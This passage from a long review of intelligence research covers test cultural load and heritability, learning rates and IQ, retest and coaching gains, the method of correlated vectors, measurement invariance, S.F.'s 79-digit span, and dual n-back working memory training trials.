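If g is a common cause, a gain in g means that one quantity has risen, and researchers can check whether scores on other tests have risen in proportion to their loadings on g. On the other accounts, g summarises many abilities, so it can rise because a few of them improved. A rise of 0.5 in B could mean that training strengthened shared bonds, or that it raised both g and A's specific part.

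General learning ability could exist on any of these accounts. If abilities support each other's growth, a person with many strong abilities may well learn new things quickly, even though "general learning ability" would not refer to a single quantity inside the person.

### Knowledge tests and reasoning tests

Kan, Wicherts and colleagues (2013), in *On the Nature and Nurture of Intelligence and Specific Cognitive Abilities*, found evidence against the common assumption that tests requiring little knowledge come closest to g. Their evidence came from the Wechsler scales, a widely used family of IQ tests. They measured each subtest's cultural load by the average share of its items that translators had to change when adapting the adult scale for 13 countries. The figure was 35 per cent for vocabulary and 22 per cent for general information, but only 1 per cent for copying patterns with blocks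 and zero for repeating digits.

The subtests with more cultural content shared more of their variation with g. The correlation across subtests was 0.82 in the children's test and 0.83 in the adults'.

Kan and colleagues also collected heritability estimates from 23 twin studies with 7,852 participants in total. Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a population that is associated with their genetic differences. Standard theories imply that knowledge tests should be no more heritable than reasoning tests, since schooling and other experiences add to differences in knowledge. Among adults, however, subtests with a higher cultural load tended to be more heritable, with a correlation of 0.40. The correlation for children was 0.30, too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

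Their explanation is that people with a genetic advantage tend to end up in environments that increase it. A child who finds reading easy reads more, learns more words and may later choose a demanding course. Twin studies can attribute the resulting difference in vocabulary to genes, even though the child learned every word from experience. So a high heritability does not show that a test is unaffected by learning.

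Kan and colleagues could not test this explanation directly. Someone who believes in a common cause could reply that working out the meanings of thousands of words over many years draws more on g than solving a few puzzles in an hour. The Wechsler scales also include many verbal subtests, which may pull their general factor towards verbal knowledge. But the pattern was similar in a study of 126 pairs of adult twins who grew up apart and took 42 subtests from several batteries.

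Whichever explanation is right, a vocabulary score is evidence of general ability only if people learned the words in the ordinary way, rather than from a lesson just before the test. A test's g loading is estimated from a particular group of people with particular histories, and it may change if some of them have drilled the test's content.

### Do high scorers gain more from practice?

If intelligence tests measure the ability to learn, people with high scores should improve more with practice. *Learning Parameters, Aptitudes, and Achievements* (Stake, 1961) describes experiments from the 1930s in which Herbert Woodrow checked this. His participants practised tasks such as adding, rearranging letters into words and crossing out letters according to complicated instructions. By the end, most of them had nearly stopped improving. In general, their gains were not significantly related to their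 intelligence scores. By 1946 Woodrow favoured the view that people have separate learning abilities for different tasks.

Other early studies had similar results. In one, students' improvement over a semester of elementary psychology correlated at −0.06 with their scores on an intelligence test.

If the spread of scores stays the same during practice, a zero correlation between intelligence and gain means that intelligence predicts the final scores exactly as well as the first ones. People who were ahead at the start would, on average, keep their lead, so these results do not mean that people with low scores caught up.

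The gain score, which is the final score minus the first, is also a poor measure of learning. Woodrow's tests were individually very reliable, with reliabilities above 0.9, where 1 means no measurement error. But suppose two tests with reliabilities of 0.9 correlate at 0.8 with each other. Subtracting one from the other removes much of what they share and keeps the errors of both. If the two sets of scores are equally spread out:

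reliability of gain = (0.9 + 0.9 − 2 × 0.8) ÷ (2 − 2 × 0.8) = 0.5

A true correlation of 0.5 between learning and intelligence would then appear as only about 0.35.

Gain scores are biased as well. Someone who has a bad day on the first test will seem to learn a lot, because their second score will probably be higher even if they learn nothing. Someone who starts near the maximum score has little room to improve. Equal gains may also represent different amounts of learning at different points on the scale. Stake concluded that such crude measures had left the true relation between learning and test scores unclear.

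Woodrow had already fitted a curve to each person's progress and used its steepest slope as the learning rate. These slopes were not closely related to intelligence either. People's learning rates correlated at only 0.36 even between two versions of the same kind of task.

Stake gave schoolchildren 12 new learning tasks and fitted 2,880 learning curves, one for each child on each task. In one task, children learned which button on an electric board went with each word. In others, they memorised lists or looked for the pattern in an array of numbers. Each curve gave the total number of errors the child would make before mastering the task. Fewer errors went with higher IQ, with correlations between 0.1 and 0.6, and of 0.3 or more on 11 of the 12 tasks. The curve's sharpness, which shows how concentrated a child's errors were at the start, correlated with IQ at between 0.1 and 0.4.

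Stake found that children with higher IQs learned somewhat better. Part of the correlation between IQ and total errors may come from differences in what the children could already do, but the link between IQ and the shape of the learning curve is harder to explain that way.

Performance on the learning tasks tended to correlate even less with each other than with IQ. The correlations for total errors were between 0.1 and 0.3, and Stake's analysis produced four learning factors instead of one. If a strong general learning ability existed separately from whatever IQ tests measure, these correlations should have been higher. But each task took less than an hour, and learning a language or a trade over several years may depend on different things.

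### Early practice, later practice and training courses

Woodrow's tasks were simple and their rules stayed the same. In *Determinants of Individual Differences During Skill Acquisition* (1988), Phillip Ackerman argued that general ability matters most at the start of learning such a task, when people have to understand the instructions and work out a method. As the method becomes familiar, how quickly people notice and compare things matters more, and eventually people differ mainly in how quickly and accurately they move. On tasks whose demands keep changing, general ability stays important because people can never make the whole response automatic.

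Van der Maas and colleagues describe a similar change with short-term memory, which learners need at first but no longer use once a skill is automatic. If this is right, someone's first attempts at an unfamiliar task are a better guide to their general ability than their performance after months of practice.

Job training courses provide evidence on a larger scale about how well test scores predict learning. In *Predicting Training Success* (1991), Malcolm Ree and James Earles studied about 78,000 US Air Force recruits training for 82 jobs. The general factor from the recruits' entrance tests was the best predictor of their final grades, and measures of more specific abilities added little.

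That is good evidence that g predicts how much people know at the end of a course. It is weaker evidence that g predicts how fast they learn, because recruits who arrive with more relevant knowledge can finish with higher grades without learning faster.

The strength of such predictions is uncertain. Employers can usually compare test scores with later performance only for the people they hired, who tend to have higher and more similar scores than the applicants as a whole. The narrower range of scores lowers the observed correlation, so researchers correct it upwards. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues argued that many earlier corrections had been much too large. They estimated the correlation between cognitive ability and job performance at 0.31, compared with 0.51 in an influential earlier review. Their estimate is for performance at work rather than in training, so it does not directly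 replace the Air Force figures.

### Different starting points, similar learning rates

In 2023 Ken Koedinger of Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues reported an "astonishing regularity" in how fast students learn. They analysed 1.3 million practice attempts by nearly 7,000 students in 27 datasets from educational software. The courses ranged from elementary school to college and included mathematics, science and languages.

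Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, set out the model behind the finding:

log-odds of a correct answer = starting level + learning rate × number of earlier attempts

Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of being right to the chance of being wrong. The model estimates a starting level and a learning rate for each student, and allows for some skills being easier than others. A typical student started at about 65 per cent correct and needed about seven practice attempts to reach 80 per cent.

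Students had very different starting levels. When ranked by starting level, a student a quarter of the way up needed about 13 attempts to reach 80 per cent, while one three-quarters of the way up needed about four. When the researchers ranked students by learning rate instead, the figures were about eight and seven. Learning rates varied far more between skills than between students.

In *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"*, Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali also found strong support for the claim that students learn at similar rates. They studied more than 15,000 users of MATHia, a mathematics tutoring program from their employer, Carnegie Learning. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* found that general chemistry students started at widely different levels but had nearly parallel learning curves. *Evaluating Individual Differences in Implicit Perceptual-Motor Learning*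 examined how people learn a sequence of movements without trying to. Across four experiments, no one was consistently better at this than the others, although the same participants differed reliably in working memory and processing speed.

The data do not support a claim as broad as Koedinger's, in Carnegie Mellon University's *The Myth of the Fast Learner*, that students who persist "will make just as much progress as anyone else". In *Critique of Paper*, Skycak points out that the model behind this claim leaves out what students learn from the lesson before they start practising. Suppose two students know nothing about fractions. After the same explanation, one gets 80 per cent of the first questions right and the other gets 50 per cent. If both then improve at the same rate, the model counts them as equally fast learners with different starting levels, although one learned far more from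 the explanation. Differences in starting level may therefore include differences in learning ability.

Skycak also objects that the learning rates are less similar than the wording suggests. The typical rate was 0.09 log-odds per attempt, and students at the upper and lower quartiles differed by 0.018, a fifth of that. This difference is small compared with the gap in starting levels, but it could matter over years of study.

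Lee and colleagues found a further problem when they fitted the same model to 26 of the 27 datasets using only each student's first ten attempts at each skill. The estimated spread in learning rates rose by a median of 118 per cent, while the spread in starting levels hardly changed. In nine datasets they also analysed short and long runs of practice separately, and in several of these the spread in learning rates for short runs was many times the original estimate.

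The length of practice might matter for two reasons. First, people usually improve quickly and then more slowly, but the model fits a straight line. A line through 200 attempts includes a long stretch with little improvement, which can hide a fast start. Second, many tutoring programs let students stop once they have mastered a skill, so fast learners provide fewer attempts, and the model pulls its estimates for students with little data towards the average.

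The average learning rate also changed in the new analyses, so a doubled spread does not necessarily mean students differ twice as much relative to the average. But the small spread in the original study clearly depends on which attempts the researchers included. The replication with MATHia users does not remove this problem if it relies on the same kind of model and data.

Students probably differ much more in their early accuracy than in their later improvement when software divides a subject into small skills and corrects mistakes immediately. They could still differ greatly in general learning ability, which might show up when they have to understand a new explanation or learn without such careful guidance.

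### Tests that include teaching

An ordinary test measures what people can do without help, while a dynamic test also includes some teaching. In a common format, a child attempts a set of puzzles, receives a standard lesson and then attempts a similar set. The examiner records the improvement or the final score. In another format, the examiner gives hints in a fixed order after each mistake and counts how many the child needs.

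The approach is meant to meet Colvin's condition of a common opportunity to learn. A child who has never seen a matrix puzzle may do badly at first and then improve rapidly after five minutes of explanation, which an ordinary test would miss. But children still come to the standard lesson with different experience, and one who has practised the puzzles for months may have little left to gain from it.

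Dynamic tests that use improvement as the score have the same problems as other gain scores. They are also difficult to validate. School marks partly reflect what children already know, which ordinary tests measure well. It would be better to compare the scores with how much the children later learn from new teaching, but that is harder to record.

How much a learning score adds to an ordinary test depends on how far the two overlap. On some of Stake's tasks, total errors correlated at about 0.5 with IQ and 0.4 with school marks. If IQ correlated at 0.6 with marks, IQ alone would account for 36 per cent of the variation in marks, and adding the learning score would raise this only to about 37 per cent. If the learning score correlated at 0.2 with IQ instead, the two together would account for about 44 per cent. A dynamic test is therefore most useful when it predicts later learning and provides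 information that an ordinary test does not.

### Correlation and cause

Even a very strong correlation between g and learning would not show that g causes people to learn well. Good teaching, better health, or a willingness to concentrate on tasks that a stranger sets could raise both test scores and the rate at which pupils learn new material.

A high g loading also does not show whether an ability influences the others or is influenced by them. Van der Maas and colleagues ran two further versions of their mutualism model. The sixteenth ability strongly improved all the others in the first version and was strongly improved by them in the second. It had the highest g loading in both. Training it could improve the other abilities in the first version but would do much less for them in the second.

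For this reason, van der Maas and colleagues warned that training working memory might not raise general intelligence, even though the two correlate strongly. A correlation across people also may not hold when one person changes. Fast typists tend to make fewer mistakes than slow ones, but most people who force themselves to type faster make more. To find out what practice does to other abilities, researchers have to give some people practice, withhold it from others and test both groups on something else.

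## Experiments on repeated testing and coaching

The simplest experiment on practice is to give people the same test twice. Most do better the second time, even without any teaching in between, and coaching usually raises their scores further. It is much harder to find out whether their general ability has risen too.

### How much scores rise

*Retest effects in cognitive ability tests* (Scharfen, Peters and Holling, 2018) combined 122 studies with 153,185 participants. Scores rose up to the third sitting and then stopped rising. *Retesting in selection* (Hausknecht, Halpert and colleagues, 2007) combined 50 studies and found an average gain of 0.26 standard deviations, or about 4 points on an IQ scale with a standard deviation of 15.

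The gain from retaking a test depends on how closely the second test resembles the first. According to the review *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, it averages 0.37 to 0.42 on the identical test and 0.22 to 0.23 on an alternate version. But if the new questions differ only on the surface, such as by using triangles instead of circles, the gain is often almost as large as on the identical test. People must therefore be learning how the questions work, not just remembering answers. Part of the gain remains several years later.

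Some kinds of test are more trainable than others. *Investigating retest effects in cognitive ability tests* (Pallentin, Rummel and Danner, 2026) reports that 203 people tested three times improved by about 10 IQ points at each retest, much more than the usual average. Gains were largest on memory tests and smallest on creativity tests. *Response Time Reduction Due to Retesting in Mental Speed Tests* (Scharfen, Blum and Holling, 2018) found that people taking mental speed tests were still getting faster at the fourth sitting.

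Findings differ on who gains most. Hausknecht (2002), in *Retaking Ability Tests in a Selection Setting*, cites a 1984 review in which people of high ability gained 0.80 standard deviations when they retook an identical test, those of middle ability 0.40 and those of low ability 0.17. Pallentin and colleagues found no reliable differences between people in how fast they improved, although their 203 participants may have been too few to detect any. In a South African coaching experiment, described below, low scorers gained more than high scorers.

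The effects of coaching vary widely between studies. Hausknecht reports an average gain of 0.15 standard deviations in 14 studies of the SAT (a US college admissions test) and 0.43 in 24 studies of other aptitude and intelligence tests. In one study of job applicants, those who attended a preparation programme scored no better than those who did not. But the applicants chose whether to attend, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

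### What could have improved

*Different Perspectives on Retest Effects in the Context of Spatial Thinking* (Fehringer, 2023) gives three common explanations for why scores rise when people retake a test. People may have improved in the ability the test measures. They may have learned things that help only on that test, such as a good method for its puzzles or the answers to particular questions. Or their first score may have been too low because the material was unfamiliar. The explanations differ in whether the gain should carry over to other tests and in how well the second score reflects ability.

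| What improved | Other tests of the same ability | Second score compared with the first |
|---|---|---|
| The ability itself | Scores rise | Equally valid |
| Skills specific to the test | Little change | Less valid |
| Familiarity with the material | Little change | More valid |

All three could happen at once, in different proportions for different people. A single test cannot separate them, so most research compares gains across several different tests.

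### The method of correlated vectors

Arthur Jensen devised the method of correlated vectors to test whether practice raises g. If it does, scores on each subtest in a battery should rise in proportion to that subtest's g loading. The researcher therefore correlates the list, or vector, of g loadings with the list of score gains.

Here is an invented battery of five subtests, with gains in standard deviations:

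| Subtest | g loading | Rank by loading | Gain | Rank by gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.80 | 1 | 0.10 | 5 |
| Matrix puzzles | 0.75 | 2 | 0.30 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 0.70 | 3 | 0.20 | 4 |
| Repeating digits | 0.55 | 4 | 0.35 | 2 |
| Copying symbols | 0.45 | 5 | 0.50 | 1 |

The rankings by loading and by gain are nearly opposite, with a correlation of −0.90. Correlating the loadings and gains themselves gives almost the same figure. Jensen would conclude that practice had improved the parts of the scores specific to each test without changing g. Such gains are often called "hollow" because they should not carry over to other tests.

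The largest application of the method to practice effects is a 2007 meta-analysis by Jan te Nijenhuis, Annelies van Vianen and Henk van der Flier, quoted at length in Branwen's *What does it take to show IQ gains?* (2014). They collected 64 studies in which a total of 26,990 people took an IQ battery twice without coaching. Gains were largest on the subtests with the lowest g loadings. After statistical corrections, the correlation between gains and g loadings was −1.06, which they interpreted as −1.00. They concluded that the gains contained no g.

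The corrected correlation of −1.06 is below −1, the lowest value a real correlation can have. The corrections enlarge the observed correlation to allow for problems such as unreliable measurements and a narrow range of loadings. If the researchers overestimate these problems even slightly, the result can fall below −1. The value therefore suggests a strong negative relation, but the exact figure depends on the corrections.

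*Practice and Coaching on IQ Tests* (te Nijenhuis, Voskuijl and Schijve, 2001), an earlier experiment with more mixed results, compared people who only retook the tests with people who received coaching. The coaching data supported the hypothesis that tests with high g loadings are harder to prepare for, but the practice data did not. Branwen's extracts give the correlation between g loadings and gains as −0.87 in both coaching conditions and −0.08 for simple practice. Jensen's analyses of practice on another test battery had produced correlations from −0.11 to −0.86.

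The 2007 meta-analysis attributed nearly all the variation between studies to sampling error and other statistical artefacts. On that view, the correlation of −0.08 from 2001 was an accident. This is possible because a correlation across a few subtests is very unstable. If the table's gain for copying symbols had been 0.10 instead of 0.50, the correlation would have been zero.

### Why the correlation can mislead

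People's g may have risen even when the correlation between loadings and gains is negative. Suppose everyone in the invented example had also gained 0.2 standard deviations in g, or 3 IQ points. This would add 0.16 to the vocabulary score, 0.09 to the symbol-copying score and amounts in between to the others. The correlation would move only from −0.90 to −0.86. The method compares the subtests' gains with one another, so larger gains in specific skills can hide a modest rise in g.

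A correlation near −1 is also easy to produce, because specific skill can account for more of the variation in scores on a subtest with a low g loading. If practice improved the specific part of all five subtests by half of that part's standard deviation, the gains would range from 0.30 on vocabulary to about 0.45 on copying symbols, and their correlation with the loadings would be −0.99. The correlation would still be strongly negative if practice also raised g slightly.

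*Psychometric problems with the method of correlated vectors applied to item scores* (Wicherts, 2017) summarises research showing that the method of correlated vectors can fail in two ways. Conor Dolan and colleagues found that it can give a strong positive correlation when g is not the main source of a difference in scores. Michael Ashton and Kibeom Lee showed in 2005 that it can also miss g when g is the source. They judged the method to be "of limited value" for finding out what is strongly associated with g, in conclusions quoted in *Method of correlated vectors demolished* (Dienekes, 2005).

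The problems are worse when researchers apply the method to the separate questions of a single test, because they usually treat each question's correlation with the total score as its g loading. Wicherts uses the example of a five-question test and groups of different ability to show why this goes wrong. One question had the highest correlation with the total in the low-scoring group, where half the people could solve it. In the high-scoring group, nearly everyone could solve it, so it hardly distinguished between people, and its correlation with the total was only 0.04. Across all five questions, the "loadings" in the two groups correlated at −0.72, although every question measured the same ability in the same way in both groups.

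The 2007 paper also reported a South African coaching experiment alongside its meta-analysis. Participants had about three hours of training on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people find the missing piece of a pattern. The gains on individual questions correlated at −0.39 with the questions' g loadings, and the loadings fell after the training. But successful teaching makes questions easier, and that alone can change their correlations with the total score, so the loadings could have fallen even if the training had raised real ability.

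Wicherts also tried the method on data for which it should obviously fail. He compared two groups on 60 matrix puzzles, but replaced one group's answers with answers to 60 questionnaire items about anxiety and anger, and then to items about personality. The method still indicated that the groups differed in g. In *This (method) is (not) fine*, a later reply to his critics, Wicherts argued that the corrections used in meta-analyses cannot repair the method.

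That demonstration concerns single questions, so it does not refute the meta-analysis of 64 studies, which used whole subtests. The finding that practice raises scores most on subtests with low g loadings is probably sound. Testing the further claim that none of the gain is in g requires a method that estimates the change in g directly.

### Measurement invariance

A better method starts with a latent variable, a quantity that researchers infer from the pattern of several measured scores. They then check whether the tests relate to this quantity in the same way at both sittings. This condition is called measurement invariance. In symbols:

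P(X | θ, v) = P(X | θ)

X is a test score, θ is the underlying ability and v is the sitting, first or second. The left side is the chance of getting a particular score given a person's ability and the sitting, and the right side is that chance given ability alone. If the two sides are equal, people of the same ability have the same chance of getting any particular score at both sittings, and any rise in the group's scores must come from a rise in θ.

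A rise in g alone cannot explain the gains in the invented battery. A rise of 0.45 would give the right average gain, 0.29, but it would predict a gain of 0.36 on vocabulary, where people gained only 0.10, and a gain of 0.20 on copying symbols, where they gained 0.50. Someone with a given level of g would therefore do better on copying symbols at the second sitting than at the first, so invariance fails. To test for this, researchers fit one model in which each test's loading and starting level must stay the same and another in which they may change. If the second model fits much better, practice has changed what at least some of the scores mean.

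Lievens, Reeve and Heggestad (2007), in *An examination of psychometric bias due to retesting on cognitive ability tests*, studied 941 candidates who took a high-stakes ability test. They compared the same people's first and second attempts, and first-time candidates with repeat candidates at the same sitting. The test showed no bias at the first attempt, but retesting introduced it. The factor behind the second scores depended less on general ability (g) and more on memory, and the second scores no longer predicted the outcome the test was meant to predict.

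These results fit the view that the candidates had learned things specific to the test. They are stronger evidence than a correlation between loadings and gains, because the analysis examined the structure of the scores at each attempt. However, people who retake an important test are mostly those who were disappointed with their first score, so they may differ less in ability than the original candidates did. That narrower range would make prediction harder even if they had learned nothing specific to the test.

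Other experiments suggest smaller changes. Branwen's extracts include a 1994 study in which nine hours of practice lowered an intelligence test's g loading from 0.46 to 0.39, so the share of score variation associated with g fell from about 21 per cent to 15 per cent. In the 2001 experiment by te Nijenhuis and colleagues, preparation lowered the test battery's average g loading only from 0.53 to 0.49. A practised test can therefore still measure g, though less well.

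Preparation does not always change what a test measures. *Measurement and structural invariance of cognitive ability tests after computer-based training* concluded that free training software could give applicants a fair chance to prepare without changing the tests' measurement properties.

When invariance fails, people may have exploited tricks at the second sitting, or confusing instructions may have held some of them back at the first, so the failure does not show which sitting gave the better measurement. Arendasy and Sommer (2017) point out in *Reducing the effect size of the retest effect* that rival explanations of retest gains imply different levels of invariance, so a detailed analysis can help to choose between them. But even complete invariance on one kind of test would not show that g had risen, because the improvement could be in a narrower ability such as spatial reasoning.

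### Watching people change their strategy

Statistical models can show that something other than g has changed, but they can't identify what. In *Do We Really Become Smarter When Our Fluid-Intelligence Test Scores Improve?*, Hayes, Petrov and Sederberg (2015) looked for the change by recording the eye movements of 35 people as they solved Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a hard version of the matrix test, in two separate sessions.

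The order in which people look at the parts of a puzzle gives some indication of how they are solving it. One person may study the pattern row by row before checking the possible answers, while another may look back and forth between the two to rule answers out. Hayes and colleagues summarised each person's sequence of glances as a set of numbers and measured how these changed between sessions. The changes accounted for about a third of the variation in people's score gains. After the researchers removed the part of the gains associated with strategy, the remaining gains were no longer statistically significant.

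With only 35 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a real remaining gain. Some people may also have looked at the puzzles more systematically because they had become better at reasoning about them. The experiment is good evidence that strategy changes along with scores, but weaker evidence that strategy explains the whole gain.

Fehringer saw a similar change within a single test. He gave 141 people a spatial test whose puzzles were grouped by difficulty, so that each group required one method. As people worked through each group, they became more accurate and looked more at the relevant parts of the puzzles. They also answered faster and with more confidence, which suggests that growing familiarity contributed to the change.

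Hayes and colleagues likened a test score to the time an athlete takes to kick a target. In a 1976 experiment, an athlete practised until he stopped improving, then watched a film about kicking technique and immediately became much faster. Kicking time depends on both strength and technique, and the film could have changed only his technique.

The comparison also helps explain why a good test of ability can be a poor test of improvement. *What does it take to show intelligence gains?* (Branwen, 2014) reproduces an example from the paper in which fluid ability accounts for 60 per cent of the variation in Raven's scores and visuospatial skill for less than 10 per cent. If fluid ability stays the same, subtracting the first score from the second removes its effect, so differences in gains must come from other factors, including those that hardly affected the original scores.

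Comparing a trained group with an untrained one removes the effect of taking the test twice, but the training may still have taught a technique that is useful on the test. An athlete who practises the high jump might kick faster because his legs are stronger or because he has learned to control his run-up. Hayes and colleagues were concerned with memory-training programmes, whose promoters often treated any gain beyond the control group's as a gain in fluid ability. They recommended using several tests of the same ability and checking whether the latent variable behind them had risen.

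### Does a practised score predict better or worse?

Universities and employers use tests mainly to predict how well applicants will do later. If everyone gained the same amount from practice, these predictions would be just as accurate, because the ranking of applicants would not change. Practice can make predictions less accurate when some people gain much more than others for reasons unrelated to later performance, or when only some have practised.

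Lievens, Buyse and Sackett (2005), in *Retest effects in operational selection settings*, studied applicants to medical school in Belgium. Those who retook the admissions tests gained about half a standard deviation on the ability test and a third of one on the knowledge test. Applicants who reached a given score on their first attempt later did better academically than those who reached it on their second.

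This fits the earlier example of a score raised by gains confined to one test, but chance could also explain it. Someone who passes on the second attempt has also failed once, and if chance affects each score, the average of both attempts will usually be a better guide than the higher one. The difference between the two groups could therefore appear even if nobody had learned anything from the first test.

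On the knowledge test, the second score predicted later performance better than the first. An obvious explanation is that many applicants studied between the two tests, and that what they learned was useful at medical school. If so, the preparation improved what the test was meant to measure.

Hausknecht's study of 4,726 candidates for police jobs in the eastern United States found the opposite of the Belgian pattern. Candidates who fell below the pass mark could retake the identical test about a year later. Scores rose on the second attempt and again on the third. Among the 1,515 people whom the force eventually hired, those who had needed more attempts did better in training and were less likely to leave. Hausknecht had predicted this, reasoning that people who keep coming back after failing are highly motivated. Repeated testing may thus have revealed persistence, which helped to predict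 success without making the score a better measure of ability.

In 2006, Thomas Coyle examined how scores changed when people retook aptitude tests. According to Branwen's extracts, he found that the changes had a zero loading on g, so people with high g did not gain systematically more or less than others. A large gain therefore does not indicate high general ability, but the later score can still be a reasonable measure of it, because most of that score was there before the gain.

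### When practice makes a test fairer

All of the above depends on the unpractised score being the true one. That score may be too low for people who are still working out what they are being asked to do, like Koretz's child with the unfamiliar answer sheet, and Fehringer notes that their second score can then be more accurate.

Unequal practice can greatly affect who is selected. Suppose a university admits everyone who scores in the top 10 per cent of unpractised applicants. If another group has the same ability but gains 0.42 standard deviations from having taken the identical test before, about 19 per cent of that group will pass, nearly twice the rate for unpractised applicants. *Computer-Based Training and Repeated Test Performance* describes how easily applicants can now prepare, through free online tests, commercial courses and forums where people share strategies and even questions.

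Testers cannot undo an applicant's earlier preparation, but they can offer everyone the same practice. Researchers have tried something similar with language models, training each model on the same task before comparing them. If gains level off after the third sitting, as Scharfen and colleagues found for ability tests in general, two practice tests would bring most newcomers close to the level they could reach by repetition alone. Practice would raise the scores, so testers would have to compare each applicant with others who had also practised.

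Equal practice would not remove every advantage. Some applicants could still pay for coaching, and people may differ in how much they gain from the same two practice tests. Equal practice would also work less well for tests of mental speed. People were still getting faster on these at the fourth sitting, so someone who had practised for months could keep a lead over a newcomer who had taken the test only twice.

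## Experiments with weeks or years of training

Taking a test two or three times raises scores by a few IQ points, but months of deliberate practice can raise them far more. Some psychologists have used long training to find out how much a single skill can improve, while others have tried to raise general ability.

### A student who learned to repeat 79 digits

Digit span, a standard part of IQ tests, is the number of digits a person can repeat in the right order after hearing them once. Most people manage about seven. In the late 1970s, a Carnegie Mellon University student named Steve Faloon (S.F. in the papers) began practising it for about an hour a day, two to five days a week. A researcher read him random digits at one per second. The next list was one digit longer if he repeated them correctly and one digit shorter if he made a mistake. After more than 230 hours of practice, his span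 had risen from 7 digits to 79, as Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Faloon reported in *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980).

S.F. had no unusual gift for memory. Ericsson recalled in Nautilus' *Not All Practice Makes Perfect* that S.F.'s achievement test scores were similar to those of other students at the university. At the end of his fourth session, S.F. said he had reached his limit at eight or nine digits.

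In the next session S.F. found a new method. He was a good long-distance runner, and he began to turn groups of three or four digits into race times (Chase and Ericsson, 1980, *Skilled Memory*). He remembered 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. Later he added ages and dates for digits that could not be times, so 896 became a very old man of 89.6 and 1943 became "near the end of World War II".

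These codes alone could not have taken him to 79. Even if he could hold seven groups of four digits, his limit would have been 28. Chase and Ericsson (1979) report in *A Mnemonic System for Digit Span* that he had trouble keeping more than three or four groups in order, and got stuck at about 18 digits. He then arranged the groups in a hierarchy, which he planned before each list began. His first version had two groups of four digits, followed by two groups of three and a last few digits that he repeated to himself. When he got stuck again, he added another level by dividing the clusters of groups into smaller clusters. Another student practised for about a hundred hours with an elaborate code of her own, in which 9365342 was 3 September 1965 at 3:42 p.m. She never developed a hierarchy, and her span levelled off at about 18 digits.

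Chase and Ericsson tested their explanation by changing the digits. When they gave S.F. lists that could not be race times, his average span fell from 15.9 to 12.7. It might have fallen further if he had not found workarounds, such as treating 564 as a time of 6:04. When every group could be a race time, his span rose from 15.3 to 19.5. They also read him one group from a list and asked for the group next to it. He took 4.4 seconds on average when both groups belonged to the same cluster and 10 seconds when they did not.

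His short-term memory itself does not seem to have grown. He never coded more than five digits as one unit or kept more than four groups in a cluster. When the researchers switched from digits to consonants after three months of practice, his span was only about six.

The experiment with S.F. separates test performance from wider ability more clearly than any other experiment on people. His digit span equalled or beat that of people who had trained their memories all their lives, and a tester who knew nothing of his history would have thought his memory extraordinary. But the researchers knew his initial span, how much he had practised, and that he had learned a way of storing digits that did not help him remember letters.

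The consonant test measured how many letters S.F. could repeat straight away, not how quickly he could have learned a code for letters. Someone who has already built one hierarchy might build a second much faster, and the test would not detect that gain in learning ability.

A follow-up study of another runner shows how a test can miss skill that someone has kept. Dario Donatelli learned S.F.'s system in a related project and raised his span from 8 digits to 104 over about 800 hours. In *Effects of 30 Years of Disuse on Exceptional Memory Performance* (2018), researchers tested him again after some 30 years with almost no practice. His span on the first day was only 10 digits, which is nearly ordinary, but he relearned the skill unusually fast and reached 19 after three more days. S.F. had needed about 60 sessions to reach 20.

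### Training working memory

S.F. practised one task and got better at it. Training a more basic ability might improve performance on other tasks too. Working memory is an obvious candidate because people who do well on working memory tests also tend to do well on tests of fluid intelligence. Redick, Shipstead and colleagues, in *No evidence of intelligence improvement after working memory training*, put the variation shared by the two at about half. They pointed out that the other half of the variation in working memory is unrelated to fluid intelligence, so training could improve working memory without improving reasoning.

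The best-known form of training is the dual n-back task. Every three seconds, a square appears in one of eight positions on a screen while a voice speaks a letter. The player presses one key if the square's position matches the one n steps earlier, and another key if the letter does. Suppose n is 2, the squares appear at the top left, in the centre and at the top left again, and the letters are K, T and M. At the third step, the player should press only the key for position. The program raises n when the player does well and lowers it when the player makes many mistakes, so the task stays hard.

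In *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory* (2008), Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported that training working memory made young adults better at reasoning. Four groups trained for 8, 12, 17 or 19 days, about 25 minutes a day, and four control groups did not train. Everyone took a matrix test before and after. The trained groups improved more than the control groups, and the groups that trained for more days improved more. According to *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity*, training accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation in the later reasoning scores.

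This was a striking claim because the training looked nothing like the test. People practiced remembering squares and letters, which cannot directly teach them how matrix puzzles work, as practice on the puzzles themselves can.

Redick and colleagues found several faults in the design. The four pairs of groups were four small studies, some with as few as seven or eight people in a group. The 8-day groups took a different matrix test from the others. The remaining groups all took the same test, but the 12-day and 17-day groups had 10 minutes for it and the 19-day groups had 20. The apparent effect of more training could therefore have come from these differences in testing. Taken separately, only two of the four studies found a gain in reasoning.

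### Active and passive control groups

The control groups in the 2008 study were passive: they took the tests but did nothing in between. A passive group shows how much scores rise from taking a test twice, but not the effect of everything else that happens to the trained group. People who visit a laboratory every day for weeks may expect to improve, feel they owe the researchers some effort, and try harder on the final test.

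An active control group trains on a different task for the same length of time. The task should be just as demanding but should not exercise the ability the researchers hope to improve. If both trained groups gain equally, the gain did not come from anything specific to working memory training.

Redick and colleagues used both kinds of control in their 2013 trial. Twenty-four young adults did 20 sessions of dual n-back, and 29 did 20 sessions of a visual search task, looking for a letter F among similar shapes. Another 20 did no training. The researchers did not tell participants that this was a training study. Both trained groups improved at their own tasks, but neither improved more than the untrained group on any of 17 other tests.

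Nevertheless, when asked whether the study had changed how they carried out their daily activities, 10 of the 23 people in the dual n-back group who answered said it had, compared with 5 of the 49 people in the other groups. Some reported they could concentrate better in class or remember orders at work. Such impressions are poor evidence that training has worked, and they suggest how strong participants' expectations could become in a study with only passive controls.

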